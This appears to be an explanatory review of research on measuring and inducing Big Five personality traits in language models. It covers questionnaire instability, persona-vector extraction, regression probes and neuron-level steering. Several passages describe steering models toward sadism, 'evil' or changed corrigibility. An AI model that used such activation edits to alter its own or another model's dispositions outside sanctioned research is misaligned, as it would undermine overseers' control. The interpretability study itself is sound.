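# Inducing and estimating personality traits in large language models from their internal representations

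## Personality traits, questionnaires and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that it acquired in training. Its replies may be warm, curt or anxious, depending on the model and the instructions it receives. Researchers describe these differences in the vocabulary of personality psychology, and at first they measured them with questionnaires, as psychologists do with people. Newer work examines the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with a trait such as agreeableness or neuroticism, use the patterns to score the model, and alter them to change how it behaves. Understanding this work requires a little background in both psychology and neural networks.

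### What a trait is

The American psychologist Gordon Allport defined a trait in 1937 as something within a person that has the capacity "to render many stimuli functionally equivalent" and to guide consistent behaviour. A person with a trait therefore treats different events as the same kind of event. Bay Path University's *Allport*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a paranoid person, who takes even a friendly "how are you today?" as a threat. A trait can also produce responses that look different. Boeree's *Gordon Allport* describes someone with a fear of communism who lumps together Russians, professors and strikers, and who may express the fear in speeches, in letters, at the ballot box or by buying weapons. Zhang, Wang and Su's *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) makes the same point about agreeableness, which may lead to reassurance in one situation and compromise in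 another.

A trait is a tendency to respond in a similar way across many situations, so a single act isn't enough to establish one. Psychologists usually ask for more, and *LLMs Aren’t Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six features that many definitions share. A trait is internal to the person, fairly stable over time and consistent across situations. It also varies between people, influences and predicts what they do, and gives a fair summary of their behaviour.

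Which traits are there? In 1936 Allport and a colleague, Henry Odbert, went through a dictionary and found 17,953 English words for distinctive personal behaviour. Many of those words overlap, and later psychologists grouped trait words by which of them tend to apply to the same people. Five broad groups kept turning up, and they became the standard description of human personality, the Big Five:

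- openness (curiosity, imagination, interest in ideas)
- conscientiousness (order, diligence, care)
- extraversion (sociability, talkativeness, energy)
- agreeableness (sympathy, cooperation)
- neuroticism (a readiness to become anxious, upset or moody)

Each trait is a scale from low to high, and everyone falls somewhere on it. Allport had reservations about such scales because he thought that, strictly speaking, no two people have exactly the same trait, so a common measure only approximates each person's own trait.

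### From answers to a score

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public collection of questionnaire items, which are short statements that respondents rate as descriptions of themselves. One of its extraversion items is "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". The respondent picks one of five answers, from "very inaccurate" (1 point) to "very accurate" (5 points). Someone who agrees with "Don't talk a lot" is probably less extraverted, so items like this are reverse-scored, and an answer that would normally earn *r* points earns 6 − *r*. The scale score is the sum of the points for all its items.

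The Mini-IPIP6, a very short questionnaire that IPIP also hosts, has four extraversion items. Here is how a moderately outgoing person might fare:

| Item | Direction | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | + | moderately accurate (4) | 4 |
| Am the life of the party | + | neither (3) | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | moderately inaccurate (2) | 4 |
| Keep in the background | − | neither (3) | 3 |

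The total is 14, on a scale that runs from 4 to 20. A respondent who answers "very accurate" to every item without reading scores 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, exactly the midpoint. Reverse-scored items therefore keep a habit of agreeing from being counted as extraversion. They also mean that a respondent, including a program, can get a middling score without having a consistent answer to the question.

The procedure is robust with people. Scores on these four items correlate at 0.75 when taken a year apart. According to IPIP, the order of the items and the number of answer options generally matter very little, and users may choose almost any format.

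### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Researchers carried these instruments over to language models almost unchanged. An early attempt with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, produced inconsistent answers. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, then built a more careful procedure and applied it to 18 models. Their prompt, the text that a model receives, opens with an instruction to answer in a way that matches a short biography (one line is "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), followed by the item and the answer scale. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer, "1" to "5", as the next piece of text, and take the most likely one, rather than having the model write a reply. Each item has its own prompt, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

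They repeated this 1,250 times per model with different combinations of biographies and instructions, then ran the checks that psychologists use on a new test. These checks measure whether items on one scale agree with each other, whether two extraversion questionnaires agree, and whether the scores relate to other measures as they do in people. Some models passed under some prompts, mostly the larger ones and those further trained to follow instructions. The spread of scores came from different prompts to one model, whereas in a human sample it comes from different people. A good result therefore shows that the model answers coherently for a range of characters, but not that it has a character of its own.

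The scores also turned out to be sensitive to the prompt. A person can answer the party item by recalling some parties, but a language model computes its answer from its weights and the entire prompt, including the item, the instruction, the answer labels and the description of the character to play. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt is both measuring instrument and respondent, and that nothing separates the words that carry the psychological content from the rest.

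To measure the size of the problem, they assembled five versions each of the character description, task instruction, item and answer labels for every item, all meant to be equivalent. For instance, "Is talkative" became "Has a lot to say", and the labels ran from 1 to 5, from A to E or from x1 to x5. Combining these versions with five different characters gave 3,125 prompts per item. They compared sets of answer probabilities using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. A distance of 1 corresponds to a full step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the average distance between equivalent prompts ranged from 0.5 to just over 1 step, depending on the model. In most of the 13 models, changes to the task instruction and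 the answer labels shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the character description did. For a substantial share of items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of character.

That last result may be somewhat overstated. The characters were everyday sketches (yoga, street photography, late-night coding) that may not imply much about a trait. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion weights.

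Larger models answer personality questionnaires more consistently, but their answers still vary with the order of the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave questionnaires to 25 open models in 250 random orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, the answers to a question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale, although only the order had changed and the researchers had switched off random sampling. Order matters because the earlier questions and answers stay in the prompt for the next question. Reasoning before answering mostly increased the spread. Rewriting the items to suit a language model ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not reduce it, so the use of questions written for humans cannot fully explain the instability. Role instructions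 also changed the scores. Models playing an antisocial patient scored higher on undesirable traits than the same models playing a helpful assistant.

Part of this failure is a lack of parallel-forms reliability, the psychologists' term for getting the same result from two versions of a test that differ only on the surface. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the term to personality profiles that change when the answer options are labelled with letters instead of numbers, or when the scale is reversed. Some of the instability may come from how researchers read the answer. The probabilities at the answer position can disagree with what the same model writes at greater length, and Schwager and colleagues leave open whether another method would give more stable results. But Tosato and colleagues scored written answers and still found instability.

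### Inside the model

Researchers have recently turned to internal representations partly in the hope of measuring personality traits better than questionnaires do. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares questionnaires with a score computed from the model's internal representations. The questionnaire scores varied more when the prompts were reworded, though the comparison favours the paper's own method.

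A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that turns up in many of these studies, there are 32 layers and each token's vector has 4,096 numbers. Every layer reads the vectors, works out an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to what was there:

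*h*(next layer) = *h*(this layer) + update

The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way. They depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next.

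Researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as extraversion corresponds to a direction. A direction is a particular mixture of all 4,096 numbers rather than any single one, just as north-east on a map combines both coordinates. In practice, as Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) explain in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, the hypothesis means that the model becomes more likely to express the concept as the vector moves along the direction. To find the direction for a trait, called a trait direction, researchers typically compare activations on text that expresses the trait with activations on text that expresses its opposite.

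With a direction *v* in hand, there are two things to do with it. One is to read. The researcher lets the model run undisturbed and computes how far an activation *h* lies along *v*:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

The other is to change, or steer. While the model is writing, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Blas and colleagues show the effect of steering in an essay about the film *Finding Nemo*. The prompt asked only for a short essay, but in a passage the model wrote while steered along a direction for sadism, it describes Nemo's worried father as "a master of manipulation and control". If α is too large, the text is no longer fluent, so Blas and colleagues stop raising it at that point.

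Reading a model's activations and changing them support different conclusions. If a projection rises with extraverted text, the activations contain information about extraversion, but the model may not use it when it writes. Steering tests whether it does. Zhang and colleagues found that internal features with similar activation statistics on trait-related text could have quite different effects when the researchers added them during writing.

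Both operations require the model's weights. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet return text and sometimes token probabilities, but they do not let customers read the residual stream or add a vector at layer 15. Outside researchers therefore work with models whose developers have published the weights. Many of these models are small. The 14 that Blas and colleagues studied have between 1 and 32 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues used a single model with 8 billion.

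### Recognising, enacting and having a trait

If a study reports finding extraversion in a language model, the result could mean at least three things. The questionnaire item "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" is enough to distinguish them.

The model may *recognise* the trait, meaning that it can identify the sentence as being about extraversion. Models are good at this with questionnaires. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models which traits various texts measured. The average F1 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 on a standard Big Five questionnaire but 0.09 on realistic replies to users' questions, even though a study of human raters had tied those replies to particular traits.

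A model that can tell which questionnaire items belong together can answer them alike, and this alone can produce a consistent personality profile. Questionnaire designers have the same concern about people, and IPIP recommends scattering the items of a scale so that respondents are less likely to notice what they have in common. Song and colleagues tested the idea by disguising the items. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have run out of things to say. The items' traits then explained 0.24 of the variation in answers, down from 0.49. Recognition fell only from 0.85 to 0.68, however, so the remaining cues could account for some of the remaining consistency.

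The model may also *enact* the trait on request. When told to play an outgoing person, it rates the party item "very accurate" and can write a convincing account of an evening spent going from guest to guest. Serapio-García and colleagues varied how strongly models did this, using 104 trait adjectives and nine levels of intensity. This is imitation, because the model is following the prompt's description of a character, as a shy actor could when playing an outgoing one.

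To *have* the trait as a disposition, the model would have to show the tendency across situations without being told to. A language model does not go to parties, and Zierahn and colleagues single out "I am the life of the party" as an item that does not apply to such a system. Allport's definition suggests looking instead for different acts that serve the same function. An extraverted chat model might write long and lively replies, ask its users questions, and advise a nervous guest to walk up to strangers and say hello. If these behaviors occurred together across many conversations with no persona prompt, it would be reasonable to speak of a disposition. A "5" on the questionnaire is weak evidence for any of this, and models' self-descriptions often fail to predict their behavior.

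Zierahn and colleagues conclude that language models do not fully meet any of the six features of a human trait. But their evidence comes mostly from questionnaires and has the faults of that method. Activations offer a different kind of evidence, but they can also leave it unclear whether a model recognises a trait, enacts it or has it as a disposition. A direction that separates stories about partygoers from stories about recluses may only show that the model recognises the trait, which it must do to follow a novel. If adding that direction makes the model write like a partygoer, the researcher has found a way to make it enact the trait. To show a disposition, researchers would also need to measure where the model's activations lie along the direction when the prompt describes no character, whether they stay near that point across situations, and whether the model's behaviour varies with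 them.

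## Extracting a direction for a trait from a model's activations

Most recent studies find a trait direction using a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 as "persona vectors", a name that many papers now use for trait directions in general. The method compares text that a model writes as, say, an extravert with text that the same model writes as an introvert. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the text is hard because the direction will contain every systematic difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the trait.

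### The recipe

The researcher needs a list of questions and two opposite instructions. In an early attempt at this kind of work, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, told a model to be highly extroverted and to "speak passionately about meeting new people", or to be deeply introverted and mention its enjoyment of quiet. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction. From there the steps are:

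1. Have the model answer each question under the high-trait instruction and under the low-trait one.
2. Have a judge model, a language model that rates text, score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Discard the failures.
3. Run the remaining responses through the model and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
4. Average over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each set.
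5. Subtract one mean from the other.

The trait direction is therefore

*v* = mean(high) − mean(low)

Step 2 filters the responses because the model may refuse, ignore the instruction or produce nonsense. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps a response only if the judge gives it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a direction for altruism, keeps a pair only if the altruistic response scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. A drawback of filtering is that the direction then depends partly on the judge's idea of the trait, and a strict cut-off favours responses that express the trait most blatantly.

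Researchers can also give the model prewritten text instead of having it generate its own. For each trait, Blas and colleagues used 1,000 short first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others", half expressing the trait and half its opposite. Every model they studied processed the same statements, so differences between models could not come from differences in the text they generated. However, a model's activations when it processes prewritten text may differ from those when it generates its own.

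The procedure is easy to automate, and researchers now run it on long lists of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from 240, with 2,400 responses for each pole of each trait.

### A worked example

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token instead of thousands. Its high-extraversion responses have a mean activation of (4, 2), and its low-extraversion responses have a mean of (1, −2). Then

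*v* = (4, 2) − (1, −2) = (3, 4)

The length of this vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1. Now the model writes a new response, whose activation is (2, 1). Its projection is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

This number means little on its own. The two original means project to 4.0 and −1.0, so their midpoint is 1.5, and the new response falls slightly on the extraverted side. A response that projects to zero would be on the introverted side, not neutral. The midpoint itself depends on how extreme the two instructions were.

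The activation (−2, 4) also projects to 2.0, although it is some distance from (2, 1). Projecting onto a direction discards every difference at right angles to it. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, so two responses with the same extraversion score can still differ in 4,095 dimensions.

### Which tokens and which layer

The recipe averages over the response, but some studies use the prompt instead, often only its last token, by which point the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does this with about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. Because the prompt includes the instruction, a direction computed from its tokens may reflect the word "extroverted" and nothing about how the model then behaves. Response tokens are closer to behaviour, but a direction computed from them also reflects the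 response's vocabulary and punctuation. For models that write out their reasoning first, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) averages only over the text after the reasoning.

The choice of token from which a vector is extracted can affect how many concepts are steerable. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested vectors for 512 concepts. When the vectors always came from the same token, 49.3% of the concepts were steerable. Choosing the token separately for each layer raised this to 78.2%.

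Every layer has its own activations and therefore its own version of *v*. Researchers usually choose a layer near the middle of the model. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that steering in Llama-7B-Chat improved up to about layer 13 and then declined. *Persona Matters* uses the layer halfway through each model for all traits.

A trait's direction depends on the layer it is extracted from. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares directions across layers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The directions change gradually through the early layers, shift sharply at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stay much the same to the end. A vector extracted before the sharp shift may not work in the layers after it. To avoid relying on one layer, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) stores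 Big Five directions from layers 8 to 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and steers with eight of them at once.

Searching for the best layer doesn't always give a clear answer. Herrmann and colleagues tried five layers and five steering strengths in each of four models and had a judge model rate the trait and the coherence of the output. The highest-scoring layers were 0, 9, 23 and 31. This spread may be mostly noise, because the search was coarse and used only four test traits.

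### What else differs between the two sets

Subtraction removes what the two sets of text have in common and leaves all the differences between them. Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so the topic largely cancels, but differences in the form of the answers may remain.

Blas and colleagues recorded activations in two ways. They either inserted a personality statement as the model's own reply to "Tell me about yourself", or asked whether the statement described the model and inserted "Yes" or "No". They then trained probes to tell the two poles of a trait apart and tested them on statements held back from training. Across 14 models and all their layers, probes on the yes/no activations were perfect in every case, while probes on the plain statements were perfect in 0.60% of cases. A probe that got 98% of the plain statements right would not have counted as perfect. Blas and colleagues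 attribute the difference to the words "Yes" and "No", which are very easy to tell apart. The yes/no result alone could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that these models represent personality very clearly.

The same problem occurs outside personality. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task in which the model labels one sentence as contradicting another or following from it. The models' failures were nearly all on contradictions, which they labelled "entailment". Subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes therefore mostly gives the difference between the two labels, rather than a direction for better reasoning. The proposed remedies are to balance the labels across both sets, to swap the labels in half of the material, or to remove the part of the vector that directly raises the probability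 of a label.

Balancing the labels helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomised whether A or B stood for the target behaviour, and did the same with yes and no. Although this averaged the labels out of the vectors, the vectors still worked better under some labels than others, and the favoured label varied between the paper's 40 datasets. For several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the target behaviour on nearly half of the inputs.

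In free text, which has no answer labels, style can confound the direction instead. When Allbert and colleagues made a model shy, it answered a question about marketing with "I-I think I can help with that" and nervous laughter. A direction drawn from such responses will include stammering as well as shyness. Using pairs of texts that describe the same situation reduces some of the differences unrelated to the trait.

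Allbert and colleagues also had a problem with their comparison set. They collected activations at layer 18 of a version of Llama 3 8B for 179 traits, from "introverted" to "sadistic", and subtracted the activations of neutral responses, not those of the opposite trait. The difference therefore includes whatever changes when the model plays any character. Suppose the neutral mean is (0, 0), the extravert's is (3, 5) and the introvert's is (−3, 5), where the second number rises whenever the model is in character. The two trait vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.47, though they should be opposites. Subtracting the introvert's mean from the extravert's gives (6, 0), which removes the common part. When Allbert and colleagues grouped their vectors by closeness, most groups made sense ("anxious", "timid" and "shy" were together), but "homebody" was grouped with "outgoing" and "sociable".

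The choice of questions also affects which aspects of a trait the direction covers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted a model's "evil" responses into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in response to a wounded ego, and harm for an ideal. The last two were rare, partly because the questions seldom prompted them. By the same logic, if all the extraversion questions were about parties, the direction would represent partygoing. The format of the text mattered less. Vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories each raised the judge's rating of evil in the other two formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was small and statistically uncertain.

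### Other ways to compute a direction

The term "difference of means" has become rather loose. As *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* points out, some of the methods that go by this name use a single pair of prompts with no averaging, and others do not take a mean at all. The main options are:

| Method | What it finds | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | The step from one mean to the other | High or low |
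| Logistic probe | The direction that best separates the two sets | High or low |
| Linear regression | The weights that best predict a score | Graded scores |
| Singular value decomposition | The direction of greatest spread | None |

Allbert and colleagues suggest another method, in which one subtracts within each pair of responses and then averages the differences. If all the pairs are complete, this gives the same vector as the difference between the means.

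Unlike the other methods, singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to principal component analysis, does not take the trait into account. If changes of topic moved the activations by 10 units and changes in extraversion moved them by 5, SVD would return the direction for topic. Applying it to the differences within pairs removes much of the effect of topic, but the result then depends on how the calculation is done. Im and Li consider the ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The differences have no spread, so principal component analysis finds no direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that first flips the sign of each difference at random. In this ideal case, the differences then lie at two opposite points, and the greatest spread is along the line between them, which is the direction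 of the trait.

Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to every low activation brings the low activations closer to their high partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This follows from the definition of a mean and holds for any data. It does not show that the model's behaviour will change, or that the difference between the sets is the trait.

Their experiments are more informative. They steered Llama-7B-Chat towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked best for all seven. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, it raised the average probability of the target answer to 86%, compared with 79% for a classifier and 64% for the leading principal component of the differences. But in open-ended answers, the classifier worked best for three of the seven,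 including corrigibility, where its lead was wide. None of the seven is a Big Five trait, but Blas and colleagues compared six kinds of steering vector for personality and also got the best results with a mean difference.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of extraction method hardly matters. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors with principal components and finds behavioural effects of similar size, even for two vectors more than 120 degrees apart. Many directions may therefore produce the same behaviour. But two vectors that barely change the output would also have similar effects, so the comparison is most informative when both vectors clearly change it.

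Regression suits personality because traits are matters of degree, and a mean difference can only use two groups. It fits

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a vector of weights that serves as the trait direction, and *b* is a constant. The best predictor of a trait is not always the way activations move when the trait changes. Suppose the first of two numbers is the trait plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best prediction subtracts the second from the first, so *w* = (1, −1). When the trait rises, though, only the first number changes, and the activation moves along (1, 0), which is also what a mean difference would give. Here regression is the better tool for reading the trait, and the mean difference is better for steering. Logistic probes have the same property.

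Both also have one weight for every number in the activation, so they often have many more weights than training examples. When they do, they can fit the training data perfectly even if the labels are random, so the only meaningful test is on data not used in the fit.

### 406 characters with scores

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression for all of the Big Five traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Prince Hamlet and Homer Simpson. For every item, the model gave a rating and a short explanation in the character's voice. They added up the ratings to get a score for each trait, using emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, in place of neuroticism. They used the explanations as descriptions of the character.

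Tony Soprano, the mob boss from *The Sopranos*, strongly agrees that he doesn't mind being the center of attention, but disagrees that he starts conversations. His ten extraversion answers total 37 on a scale from 10 to 50. They are not entirely consistent, since he describes himself as uneasy around people he doesn't know well but also as comfortable with new people.

Frising and Balcells then gave the descriptions back to the same model, told it to respond accordingly, and asked it ten questions. Some left room for personality ("Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision"), while others left very little ("What are the three primary colors?"). At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt, and the average over the response. Before fitting the regression, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same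 score on a trait. This made the directions more stable, but it left each regression with at most 41 data points to fit thousands of weights, because a trait score is the total of ten answers worth 1 to 5 points each.

The directions did pass a test on new material. Frising and Balcells prompted the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, and projected the activation of the last prompt token onto the direction. The projections separated high from low adjectives cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. The directions for different traits were also nearly at right angles. The model's activations therefore contain information about a trait described in the prompt, and projecting onto a single direction is enough to extract it. This is evidence of recognition.

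The directions of greatest variance, found with SVD, were almost at right angles to the regression directions at the last prompt token. They tended to coincide for different traits, and they changed completely depending on which tokens the activations came from. The largest differences between the characters' activations therefore didn't correspond to their Big Five scores. Frising and Balcells liken these results to the work of Allbert and colleagues, who they say found a single direction for all of personality, but Allbert and colleagues computed a separate vector for each trait.

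To test steering, Frising and Balcells showed the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to pick the five that fitted it best. They added the extraversion vector at the last token of the prompt, in all layers. The vector from the prompt average worked best. As its strength rose from negative to positive, the model's choices went from introverted to extraverted without reversing. The vector from the response average was less reliable, the one from the last prompt token never got beyond a split of about 60 to 40, and the SVD vectors had no systematic effect. This was not a hard test, because six of the ten statements (the paper counts five) also appear in the questionnaire that supplied the scores.

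The vector no longer had any effect when the prompt included a few words describing a character. When that character was extraverted, the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, even at strengths that should have made it introverted.

Steering barely changed open-ended text either. Frising and Balcells print stories about a difficult decision, generated at steering strengths from −0.5 to 0.5. The stories concern different dilemmas but have much the same sensible tone. Nobody rated these texts, so a subtle effect could have gone unnoticed. The method may also have been too weak for long answers, because it changed the activations only at the last prompt token. Blas and colleagues added their vectors at every token of the response and got strong effects in essays.

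### When the model supplies its own labels

In this study, Llama 3.3 70B produced the scores, the descriptions and the activations. The regression therefore shows that the model's activations can predict the scores that the same model gives a character. Those scores may be accurate, since the model has presumably processed a lot of text about characters such as Tony Soprano. Frising and Balcells checked that the scores fell within the range of 300,000 human respondents, but this shows only that a person could have such scores, not that they are accurate for these characters. They report no comparison with the empirical baseline available on the website from which they took the list of characters.

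Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, can also distort the labels. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models separately on normal and reverse-scored items. If the answers reflected a trait, both sets of items should give about the same profile. The study concludes that response bias governs the apparent consistency of the models' answers. Those models were not answering in character, so the result may not fully apply here. A bias that is the same for every character would shift all the scores equally and change only the constant *b*. But if the model agrees more readily as some characters than as others, the characters who tend to agree would score as less emotionally stable, because eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-scored. The regression would then build that error into the direction.

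The characters can also be identified from their descriptions. When Frising and Balcells showed ChatGPT the descriptions of Tony Soprano and of Lady Mary Crawley from *Downton Abbey*, its first guess was right both times, with a stated confidence of 95%. A model can also pick up a character's voice. Given one of Tony's explanations, a Llama model named the primary colors and added, "Next thing you know, you'll be askin' me what the alphabet is." Averaging over many characters dilutes any one voice, but if the disagreeable characters are disproportionately gangsters and tycoons, the agreeableness direction will partly encode those character types.

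This matters little to someone who only wants to steer this one model, because the model's own representation of extraversion may be what they need. A claim about extraversion as psychologists understand it needs labels from another source, such as human ratings of the same characters. Fitting the regression without whole franchises and then predicting their characters' scores would also help show how much the direction depends on which characters were used.

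## Finding single neurons and sparse features tied to a trait

When a direction for shyness also contains stammering, researchers have no easy way to remove the stammering. Splitting the direction into a few hundred smaller parts might let them see what each part responds to, drop the ones for stammering, and check whether extraversion and agreeableness share any parts. Researchers have tried this with the model's own neurons and with features that a second network learns from the model's activations.

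### Neurons that differ between the two poles

Every layer of a language model contains neurons. Roughly, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a function that keeps positive values and pushes negative ones towards zero, multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all.

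The use of neurons to induce personality goes back to Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, PersonalityBench, has 180,000 open-ended questions, about 36,000 per trait, which ChatGPT wrote from the items of a 300-item personality questionnaire and a list of everyday topics. The method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a trait's questions under a description of a high scorer, and again under a description of a low scorer.
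2. For each neuron, find the share of generated tokens on which its value is above zero.
3. Subtract the low share from the high share to get the difference δ.
4. Label the neuron "high" if δ is above 10 percentage points and "low" if it is below −10. Ignore the rest.
5. To induce the trait, raise the "high" neurons while the model writes, and hold the "low" ones at or below zero. To induce the opposite, swap the two groups.

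In Llama-3-8B this identifies around 20,000 neurons per trait, or about 4% of the total. One of them, neuron 12,975 in layer 15, has mostly positive activations when the model plays an agreeable person and mostly negative activations when it plays a disagreeable one.

The amount added to a "high" neuron depends on how well it separates the poles:

*n* ← *n* + 1.4 × *a*₉₅ × *f*(δ), where *f*(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

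Here *a*₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal values, which keeps the change in proportion to its usual activation. If a neuron is active on 45% of tokens in extraverted answers and 30% in introverted ones, δ is 0.15, *f* is 0.5, and the neuron's activation rises by 0.7 × *a*₉₅. If the gap were 30 percentage points, it would rise by about 1.1 × *a*₉₅. Without this weighting, trait scores were much the same but the text was less fluent, presumably because the weakly selective neurons have other functions.

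Deng and colleagues tested the neuron method on about 450 new questions. ChatGPT rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the intended pole, and the ratings for the two poles add up to a maximum of 10. Averaged over the Big Five, fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the trait) scored 9.61, the neuron method 9.43, a prompt with a single adjective 8.39, and a vector added at one layer 8.20. Five human judges ranked the answers to 200 questions and put the neuron method slightly ahead of fine-tuning.

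However, a detailed description of the character in the prompt also scored 9.43. The neuron method's scores were more consistent than the description's (a variance of 0.49 against 0.83) and better on neuroticism, but worse on openness. On Mistral-7B, a one-adjective prompt beat the neuron method on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The neuron method is therefore useful mainly because it needs no further training and no persona prompt at the time of use, and less because it induces stronger personalities.

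Raising the neuroticism neurons also cut accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 76.5% to 69.5%, and the model's explanations sounded anxious and unsure. Raising the conscientiousness neurons improved accuracy slightly.

### Moving a readout and moving an answer

Deng and colleagues chose neurons by comparing two ways of behaving, whereas Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared questionnaire items. They gave the model the 60 items of the BFI-2, a standard Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait, and told it to act as a classifier and name the trait each item belonged to.

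First they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the trait from the activation at the last token. With only 60 items, they trained on 59, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each item. In all the models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, accuracy rose steeply in the early layers and levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network. Accuracy was similar in models with 2 to 4 billion weights and those with 7 or 8 billion.

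They then scored each neuron in Llama-3-8B by average precision, which measures how well it picked out one trait's items from the rest. They ranked the items by the neuron's activation and, at each item of the target trait, calculated the proportion of items so far that belonged to that trait. The neuron's score is the average of these proportions. For example, if there were only three extraversion items and a neuron ranked them first, second and fifth, the proportions would be 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the score would be 0.87. The 1,000 best neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The sets for different traits overlapped much less than chance would predict, but this is partly a result of the scoring method, since a neuron that ranks extraversion items at the top has to rank the other traits' items lower.

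Harada and Hamada then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait, such as conscientiousness, as a statement about another, such as extraversion. In this example, they set the top 30% of extraversion neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on extraversion items, and the top 30% of conscientiousness neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on items about other traits. They tried the two changes separately and together, and looked at two outcomes.

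One outcome was the trait the probe predicted at layer 16, where the neurons were also changed. Raising the activations of the target trait's neurons shifted predictions to the target and rarely to other traits. Lowering those of the true trait's neurons mostly spread predictions across the remaining traits. With both changes, the probe predicted the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits.

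The other outcome was the label that the model itself produced. Even changing neurons throughout the model had a success rate of only about 50% at best, for extraversion. When the target was agreeableness or neuroticism, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. The changes had little effect for conscientiousness and openness. Changing only layer 16 had a success rate close to zero for labels, although the same kind of change at that layer had easily shifted the probe's output.

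The readout is much easier to control than the label. The probe reads the residual stream right where the changed neurons write to it, before anything can undo the change. The label comes out 16 layers later, and Harada and Hamada suggest that other components dilute or counteract the intervention along the way. The researchers also trained the probe to find any difference between the items, and the model may rely on other information when it picks a label. A change in a probe's reading is therefore poor evidence of a change in behaviour, and studies that report such a change should also measure behaviour.

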